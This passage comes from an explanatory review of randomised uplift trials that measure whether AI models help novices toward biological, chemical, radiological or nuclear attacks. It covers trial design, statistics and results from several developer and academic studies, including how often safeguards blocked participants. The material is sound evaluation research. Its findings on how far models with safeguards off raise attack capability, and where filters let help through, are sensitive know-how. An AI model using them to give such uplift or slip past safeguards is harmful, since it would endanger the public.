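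The experts suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Hong and colleagues used most of these precautions. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The platform in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* logged every request to the AI models it hosted, which would catch cheating on the platform but not on a participant's own phone.

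### Which models, and how well people use them

A trial of a model with its safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get from it, while a trial with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could do after bypassing them or obtaining an unprotected copy. To rule out danger, evaluators need the version without safeguards, as they do with benchmarks. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

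The model may also change during the trial. One expert saw a model start refusing many more requests while the study was in preparation. If participants use different versions at the same time, researchers can no longer say what they are comparing with the control group. If the whole AI group switches together, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing product. Hong and colleagues accepted this when they added GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Their trial therefore measured the effect of access to that summer's leading models.

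The remedy proposed to Paskov and colleagues is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed, numbered version of a model for as long as a study lasts. This gives a clearer result for that model. But a real attacker would probably switch to the newest model, so for a long trial Hong and colleagues' approach may reflect the threat better.

The estimate also depends on how well participants use AI. One expert expected little uplift for people who had never used it, but possibly much more for the same people after six months of practice. A trial of inexperienced users may therefore understate the danger from an attacker willing to practise. The experts suggested testing applicants' AI skill, training participants, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Researchers can also stratify participants by skill, randomising within each level so that both groups have a similar share of skilled users.

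Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course on using AI before assigning them to groups. If only the AI group had taken the course, any difference in results might have come from the extra teaching. They stratified the assignment only by whether participants preferred morning or afternoon sessions, not by AI skill. Four hours is also short compared with the months of practice a determined attacker could get.

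### Tasks and time

Romero-Severson and colleagues say a task must above all be safe, even if a beginner makes every likely mistake. After that, it should be hard enough that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because AI can't raise a success rate already near 100%. It should also resemble a step in the threat model. Finding a task that is both realistic and hard enough would take many trial runs, so they suggest starting with a realistic task and making it harder, for example by limiting time or mislabelling samples. These obstacles could bias the result if AI is especially good or bad at overcoming them.

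Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a safe task is a good substitute for a dangerous one. They would calculate how similar two tasks are from 18 features, such as each task's complexity, the knowledge it requires and how easily others could detect it. Researchers would then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. In their example, a harmless protein task has a similarity of 0.78 to a plan for acquiring dangerous materials, which gives it an 88% chance of being a valid substitute. But they made up the parameters behind that 88% for illustration. Estimating the real parameters would require measuring uplift on pairs of tasks, which nobody can do ethically for the most dangerous tasks.

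Leaving out parts of the real task also affects a trial's results. Hong and colleagues made participants choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, but they supplied a working laboratory and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. These omissions make success easier in the trial than in the real world. Their effect on uplift is harder to predict, because AI might be very useful or useless for the skipped steps.

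Longer trials give people more time to learn. Hong and colleagues, for example, allowed 39 sessions of four hours. But over several weeks, participants also have more chances to cheat or talk to each other, and developers have more time to change their models. Short trials avoid these problems but may end before participants have had much chance to benefit from AI.

### Success, partial progress and grades

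Full success is the outcome closest to the threat, but if few novices achieve it, researchers can learn little about whether AI helped. They therefore also record partial progress and speed. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task in advance, and later also tracked how far each participant got through the steps.

Success rates at later steps can mislead if only people who completed the earlier steps attempt them. Suppose that each group has 100 people. In the AI group, 60 complete step one, and 30 of those complete step two. In the control group, 30 complete step one, and 20 of those complete step two. The success rate at step two is then lower with AI (50%) than without it (67%), even though more people in the AI group completed both steps. The likely explanation is that AI helped weaker participants complete step one. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting successes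 out of everyone who started, which gives 30% with AI and 20% without it. They can also let everyone attempt every step, even those who failed the one before, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend.

When participants write plans, the outcome is often an expert's grade. Noisy grading makes real effects harder to detect, and graders may reward the fluency of AI-written text instead of its substance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends practice sessions for graders and a minimum level of agreement between them. It also recommends naming one main outcome in advance. With twenty independent outcomes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a useless model would appear to help on at least one 64% of the time.

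### Blinding, dropouts and registration

Participants know whether they have AI, and this may affect how hard they try. The guidelines suggest giving the control group the same screen with the AI features switched off, which removes differences in layout, but participants still know which features they have. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers must decide whether such effects are a distortion or a part of realistic AI use. For misuse, the answer may differ between the groups. A real attacker with AI would also be encouraged by having it, but one without AI would not be discouraged by having just been randomly assigned to the control group.

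Researchers can at least keep the people who judge the results from knowing which group each result came from. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected samples labelled with code numbers and mixed the two groups' samples together. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, specialists also graded the three groups' work blind.

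Blinding also protects decisions about the analysis. After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. If they had known who was in which group, they could have chosen a pass mark that favoured one group. They also replaced their registered statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are rare. They made both changes before they learned the group assignments, and they reported them.

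Registering a trial in advance makes such changes visible. A public registry could reveal dangerous details, so Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to run a secure one, with independent review before data collection starts.

Dropouts can undo the benefits of random assignment. If discouraged people leave the control group, those who remain are more able than average, and AI will look less useful than it is. The standard remedy is to analyse everyone in their assigned group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures.

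### How many participants a trial needs

Before a trial, researchers estimate how many people they need from the success rates they expect. For a yes-or-no outcome and two equal groups, the number in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the expected success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The value of z₁ depends on how often researchers will tolerate a false alarm. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which would wrongly find an improvement 5% of the time if AI made no difference. The value of z₂ depends on statistical power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and is 1.282 for 90% power.

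From simulations based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The calculation is:

- (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.57
- 0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596 = 0.393
- (0.404 − 0.188)² = 0.0467
- 8.57 × 0.393 / 0.0467 ≈ 72

A slightly fuller version of the formula gives 75, the number they planned for. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. To detect a doubling of that rate to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 people per group, or 700 in all. They calculate that their actual sample gave them about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

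| Success without AI | Success with AI | False-alarm rate | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 5% | 90% | about 75 |
| 6.6% | 28.2% | 5% | 90% | about 50 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 5% | 90% | about 350 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 5% | 95% | about 440 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 0.5% | 90% | about 600 |

The table's second row shows that a low success rate in the control group is not a problem in itself. If AI had still added 21.6 percentage points, 50 people per group would have been enough. So Romero-Severson and colleagues are right to want tasks that the control group fails, as long as people using AI can complete them. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, even doubling the success rate adds only a few percentage points.

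Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to estimate success rates more accurately. Forecasts could also help. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27% for this trial. Those predictions were still too optimistic, but planning around them would have meant recruiting nearly 120 people per group instead of 75.

Most uplift studies are smaller than this. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two groups, has 90% power to detect a rise from 10% to about a third, but would probably miss a rise from 10% to 20%. Vaccaro and colleagues list misuse trials with as few as eight people per group.

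### Whether to test hypotheses at all

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants do at each step, including their mistakes and how they use the AI. In early runs at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. It took only a few people to observe this error, which a success rate would not have revealed. The observation also suggests a possible safeguard, which is that models could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

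They also argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, which is hard to reconcile with how developers use these trials. As the previous section described, Anthropic set a threshold for one of its trials at five times the control group's score. A developer comparing a result with a threshold needs to know how much the result could be due to chance. Variation between people also seems a reason to recruit more participants rather than give up on measuring the average effect.

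One proposed rule of thumb for sample size is to divide one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will succeed. Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and a control group to know whether AI was the cause.

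Vaccaro and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a fivefold increase. If 6.6% of the control group succeeds, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 45 people per group, compared with 440 for a doubling. The effect size a trial is designed to detect thus affects the sample size far more than the choice between 90% and 95% power. A fivefold increase seems a lenient standard, because AI could quadruple the number of successful attackers without reaching it.

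*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also favours formal tests but puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, since early errors could mislead a young field. With 350 people per group, a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at the 5% threshold, but only about a 64% chance at the stricter one. That may be acceptable in a study of office productivity, but Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities make more sense for a dangerous capability, because a missed effect could lead a developer to release a model without adequate safeguards.

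When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Suppose 8 of 100 people succeed in each group. The estimated effect is zero, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 6 points. An evaluator could call this result reassuring if they had decided in advance that a 10-point increase would be tolerable, but not if they were worried about a 5-point increase.

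A trial can combine detailed observation with formal testing. Hong and colleagues, for example, kept chat logs and search histories as well as success rates. A ten-person study can show how AI helps or misleads people, and may be the best use of a small budget, but it can't support a claim that a model is safe.

### Results that age

By the time researchers publish a trial, developers have usually released better models and people have become more skilled at using them. Repeating a trial on a new model means recruiting new participants.

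The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested sharing tasks, so that teams don't have to design each trial from scratch, and using AI more in the research itself. Another suggestion was to study gradual product launches. When a company gives a new model to some customers before others for purely practical reasons, researchers can compare the two groups almost as they would in a trial. This is promising for studying productivity, but it would reveal little about weapons because few customers are trying to make them. Vaccaro and colleagues would use past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores and run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying.

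### Standards for reporting trials

One expert complained that developers' reports often leave out basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Medical researchers dealt with a similar problem through CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. It includes a diagram showing how many people were assigned to each group, how many were lost to follow-up and how many were analysed. An extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items for trials of medical AI, such as which version of the software patients or doctors used. Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 edition of CONSORT. But the medical checklists are designed for treatments that stay the same throughout a trial, and they offer little guidance on control group participants who get access to AI on their own.

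*STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with 23 experts, lists details that evaluation reports should include in six areas, from the threat model to the interpretation of results. Its main checklist is for benchmarks, and an appendix gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies, but several of the checklist's questions also suit trials. These cover what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release, and whether they disagreed. The checklist assesses only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed trial could still get full marks.

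RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both uplift studies and benchmarks, and is partly for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) who must meet the EU's evaluation requirements. The most detailed standard specifically for trials is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which has 33 guidelines that researchers can use to plan a trial and reviewers can use to judge one. It also defines levels of openness. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At higher levels, they also share their data and code, and then an independent party checks these. At the highest level, other teams repeat the analysis or the whole study.

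Full openness is difficult when the data include conversations about dangerous biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers give sensitive details to an independent body and publish its statement about them. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approve publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board but no authority over the trial's design. Under the 33 guidelines, researchers should disclose such ties, because a company with a stake in the result could influence the choice of tasks or measures. According to the paper that proposes the guidelines, small teams may lack the resources to follow all of them, and nobody has yet tested whether following them makes trials better.

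## Uplift trials on written and computer-based tasks

In many uplift trials, participants work entirely on computers. They answer questions, write plans or solve problems, some with AI and some without, and experts or software mark the results. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but they measure the quality of what people write without testing whether it would work.

Two early trials, both published in 2024, found little effect. RAND asked 15 teams to write plans for a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts with only the internet. The difference for students was 0.25 points, and neither difference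 was statistically significant. RAND's models dated from summer 2023, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, and companies have long since replaced GPT-4, so neither result is good evidence about current models.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a broader trial with newer models. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

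Ten of the participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, spent two months on six sets of questions. These included the VCT, SecureBio's tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare the same person's results in both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer computing problems, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

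Participants had plenty of time, from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology, the longest task. Those working with AI could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% overall. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The results varied widely:

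| Task | Time limit | Score without AI | Score with AI | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| A computing problem about gene fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16, although they describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. An accuracy of 5% without AI corresponds to odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%, which is about three and a half times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI were exactly 5%, that range would put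 accuracy with AI between 12% and 27%.

The control group, who had no AI, scored low on the VCT partly because SecureBio had already removed the questions that non-experts like them could answer with web search. Their score of 5.1% is about what someone would get by guessing on questions with four statements. If SecureBio had kept the easier questions, people without AI would have scored higher and the ratio would probably have been smaller. AI did help people with questions they couldn't answer with a search engine, but the ratio of 5.4 is a poor estimate of how much it helps with a virology problem of average difficulty.

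Long-Form Virology was the only set of tasks with no gain, probably because everyone started with the key paper. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and graded the last part of the task without it. Only about 15 people attempted the task, too few to distinguish no effect from a moderate one.

Uplift also depended on how long participants worked. They recorded their best answer every 30 minutes. With AI, scores on most tasks kept improving, while scores without it hardly changed. A trial that stopped after half an hour would have found less uplift.

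### Novices, experts and models working alone

On three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts, who had the internet but no AI. On the VCT, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The exception was the molecular biology test, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The experts might have done considerably better with another hour. The comparison does show that a patient novice with AI can match the answers an expert would give in a short consultation, which matters because many people have no expert to consult.

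Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5%, against 42.2% for novices with AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the novices messaged most, scored 37.6% on the VCT in SecureBio's own testing, so novices who copied its answers might have gained about ten points.

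Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the models too little. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is sensible if the checker can recognise a mistake, but these participants mostly couldn't. On a test with all-or-nothing marking, overruling the model on a single statement can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Greater deference was associated with higher scores in this trial, but deferring to a model that is sometimes wrong would be dangerous for anyone handling real materials.

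On Humanity's Last Exam, the order was reversed. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone and 10.7% for the average model. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models working together do well on open-ended questions. Leaked questions may also explain the result, since some participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop using it early. The trial also included at most 18 of the exam's questions, so the novices' lead over the best model is little more than one answer.

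### Ten people and nearly 400 answers

The results on the six sets of questions come from only ten people, who gave nearly 400 answers between them. Asking each person more questions gives a more precise measure of how those ten perform, but it doesn't show how other people would. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which ordinary novices lack.

The researchers alternated the ten people between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of assigning them at random. Alternation removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but what people learn from AI on one question may help them on the next question without it, which would make AI's effect look smaller. The effect could also look larger if people who are used to having AI get frustrated and give up sooner when they lose it.

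Most participants who answered written questions were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to spend 90 minutes struggling with a virology question they didn't understand. A determined attacker without AI might have tried harder, so the uplift for such a person might be smaller.

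The trial's conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use is too broad. It rests on participants' written comments, in which 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But many of the questions concerned laboratory methods with ordinary uses, which a model might reasonably explain. When the researchers gave Long-Form Virology to four models directly, two refused most or all of the requests. The safeguards of mid-2025 therefore let through a lot of useful biology, but their effectiveness varied by task.

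Participants were also overconfident. When they reported being 100% certain, they scored an average of about 45% with AI and 35% without it. In a real project, people who are sure of a wrong answer may not look for the mistake until something fails.

### Drafting an attack plan and revising one

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a trial in which Amazon tested one of its models before release. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The paper reports 527 "red teams" in one place and 527 participants in another, so each team was apparently one person. Most participants had to have taken at least one relevant university course without completing a degree in the field. The nuclear task had no minimum course requirement.

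Each participant received a scenario and wrote a plan for it. There were three groups of roughly equal size:

- One group planned for six hours with only the internet, then returned on a second day to revise their plans for four hours with the model.
- One group planned with only the internet and did not return.
- One group planned with the model from the start and did not return.

This design separates two ways AI might help. Comparing plans that people drafted with and without the model measures what Amazon calls generative uplift. Comparing the two versions of each returning participant's plan measures revisionist uplift, the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan.

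The measure of revisionist uplift has a serious weakness because it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of extra time. Everyone who returned on the second day had the model, so nobody spent four more hours revising a plan with only the internet. A fourth group that did so would have shown how much plans improve with extra time alone.

Technical experts and specialists in terrorism, crime or security graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Staff first removed telltale remarks such as "the LLM told me". At least four experts graded each plan, scoring the accuracy and completeness of every stage and estimating the plan's chance of success. Amazon counted uplift as material only if some score improved by at least a tenth of its scale (one point on a scale from 0 to 10) and the gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of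 comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for drafting and for revising.

Only radiological plans met this standard, and Amazon describes the result as slightly above the threshold. The clearest gain was in the technical quality of newly drafted plans. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not their science. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In at least one domain, the results for drafting and revising changed significantly in opposite directions, so a trial of only one of them would have been misleading.

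For biology, the lack of material uplift is only weak reassurance. People drafted 49 biological plans with the model and 90 without it. If scores on the ten-point scale had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 2 points, and Amazon corrected for 30 comparisons, a true gain of one point would reach significance only a little over a third of the time. The standard deviation and the number of comparisons are guesses, but they show how correcting for many comparisons to limit false alarms can make a real gain hard to detect.

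### Good instructions, poor plans

Amazon also asked experts whether the model's instruction was as good as an expert teacher's, and how likely the plans made with its help were to succeed. The table gives their average estimates of the chance that an attacker would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material.

| Domain | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Chance of delivery, technical experts | Chance of delivery, operational experts | Amazon's warning level | Material uplift |
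|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 23% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 25% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 25% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 14% | 17% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows have almost the same share of expert-level instruction, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Good instruction evidently doesn't guarantee a better plan, since people may fail to use it or may have found equally good material online. An evaluator who looked only at the model's answers would have judged the two domains equally worrying.

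The warning levels are harder to defend. Amazon took them from historical records, using the share of past plots that got as far as releasing an agent or, for the nuclear level, the share of stolen material that was never recovered. The chemical level of 55% is based on 387 plots, but the radiological level of 7% is based on 42, of which three went ahead. If Amazon had used the same level for all four domains, every domain would have reached 7% and none would have reached 55%. Amazon did not use these levels to find material uplift, which it assessed by comparing plans made with and without the model.

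Amazon responded by training the model not to give the kinds of help found in the trial and by updating its content filters. When the company repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This was a good use of an uplift trial because a benchmark score could have shown that the model knew a lot about radiation, but not that people were writing better plans because of it.

### Anthropic's trials

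Anthropic has run several trials in which people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. For Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people, a version of Claude without safeguards, and graders from the consultancy Deloitte with a detailed marking scheme. It compares seven AI developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

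Amazon's study summarizes earlier trials in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The 2.53 is a ratio of average marks, not of success rates, and it can't be compared with the odds ratio of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues. Ho and Berg give 25% as the control group's score in one of Anthropic's trials. If the control group here scored the same, the Opus 4 group scored about 63%, but a plan with that mark could still fail because of a single missing step.

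In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial for Claude Mythos Preview that addressed this problem. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The marking scheme listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
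|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone with tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as a notable capability.

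These averages are unstable because the groups were small. People using Opus 4.6 made, on average, one more critical error than people using the older Opus 4.5. This probably doesn't mean that the newer model was worse at biology, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three, and the two groups may have differed in ability. If such differences can explain that gap, they could also explain part of the 2.3-error improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

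### Small trials of stronger models

Anthropic's later studies have tended to test teams or specialists, often without a control group. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists wrote scenarios for a catastrophic attack, all with the model's help. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The study gives some evidence of what people could achieve with the model, but its estimate of the uplift depends on the graders' opinion.

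In June 2026, Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos 5 by giving the biological task to five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. Such a team probably resembles a serious group of attackers more than a lone novice does. All five teams' plans had critical gaps. In the chemistry trial, seven people with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but one unusually strong or weak chemist in a control group of three could change the result considerably.

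The same report describes an exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in language models. Two of the generalist teams outperformed every specialist team, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The ranking fits that suggestion, since generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time if all six teams were equally good. But six teams are too few to rule out a real advantage for specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs.

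The speed of the work may be the more important result. Graders estimated that each of the six plans for Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams had 16 hours. Nobody timed a team without AI, so the true saving could be quite different. But if it is anywhere near that estimate, trials that score only the quality of a finished plan miss much of what AI offers experts.

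Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable for one release, but over several releases small improvements could add up to a large one without prompting a new trial (the "boiling frog" problem).

### The UK's study of written protocols

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied whether non-experts can write feasible protocols for recreating a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made them almost five times as likely to succeed as people with only the internet. CSIS gives what appears to be the same result as 4.7 times the odds, so the ratio of success rates may be lower.

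Even so, the effect is large, and the outcome is closer to real success than a multiple-choice score. The institute also tested the capability in a physical laboratory, which provides stronger evidence that a protocol is feasible than expert opinion alone.

This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's trial, in which even biologists with doctorates failed to write a complete protocol. The tasks may differ in difficulty, and the marking standards may differ too. Anthropic's marking scheme treats 18 errors as fatal, while the other trial might count a protocol as feasible if a competent worker could make it succeed with some adjustment. Until evaluators use the same tasks and marking schemes, reports of a large effect in one trial and of failed plans in another can both be accurate.

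### From an expert's grade to real success

No one carries out the attack plans in these trials, so a grade is an expert's prediction of what would happen. Experts often disagree. In Amazon's study, technical experts put the average chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, and operational experts put it at 19.6%. Anthropic reports that three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, which meant it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Averaging the grades of more experts reduces the effect of random disagreement, but the average will still be wrong if a whole profession tends to be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

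The difference in grades between groups is more trustworthy than the grades themselves. If graders are too harsh on everyone, plans written with and without AI lose similar marks, and the difference between them may not change. This is true only if graders make the same errors for both groups, and the fluency of AI-written text may cause their errors to differ.

The chance of success is also far from proportional to marks. Suppose a protocol has 18 places where a fatal error could occur, and errors are independent and equally likely at each. An average of 6.6 errors, as with Opus 4.6, then gives a 0.03% chance of a protocol with no errors. An average of 4.3, as with Mythos Preview, gives 0.7%, which is 27 times as high but still very low. At Anthropic's marker of 1.8 errors, the chance would be 15%. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest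 success could rise quickly after a long period in which every plan fails.

Attackers can also correct their mistakes as they work, which a graded plan doesn't allow for. If they fixed half of the errors, the chances for averages of 6.6 and 4.3 errors would rise to about 3% and 10%, though novices might not notice that many.

Anthropic cautions that the procedure in its virology trial remains difficult even for experts with perfect instructions. For novices, practical skill may be a larger obstacle than the quality of their instructions. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, although participants used models from the same period as those that more than tripled accuracy on written and computing tasks.

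## Uplift trials in physical laboratories

A laboratory trial measures physical outcomes, such as whether cells are alive or whether a sample contains enough virus, so nobody has to predict whether a plan would work. Such trials are rare because they take months and need a working laboratory. The largest public one is the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

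### Five tasks with harmless materials

Hong and colleagues used five harmless tasks to test the laboratory skills a person needs to recreate a virus from its genetic sequence. The warm-up was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to join pieces of DNA into two specified molecules (molecular cloning), and to make cells produce a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The last task was to measure the amount of genetic material in a sample. The researchers chose unrelated materials for the tasks so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous.

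Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure and learn to use the equipment by themselves. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Of the 153 participants, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Staff tested the samples blind.

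The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI achieved this, and so did five people without it.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
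| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

People with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. They did less well at cloning. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it, but only 4 of those 14 also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of the 9.

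The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without it (55.3%). If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and a gap that large would occur 2.5% of the time. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. A simple correction would lower the threshold from 5% to 1.25%, and neither result would meet it. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, typically in three attempts instead of four. These results are decent but inconclusive evidence that AI helps novices grow cells.

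### What the trial rules out

The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The result rules out the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect, but not a doubling. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In its summary of the trial, Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the comparison. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

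Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

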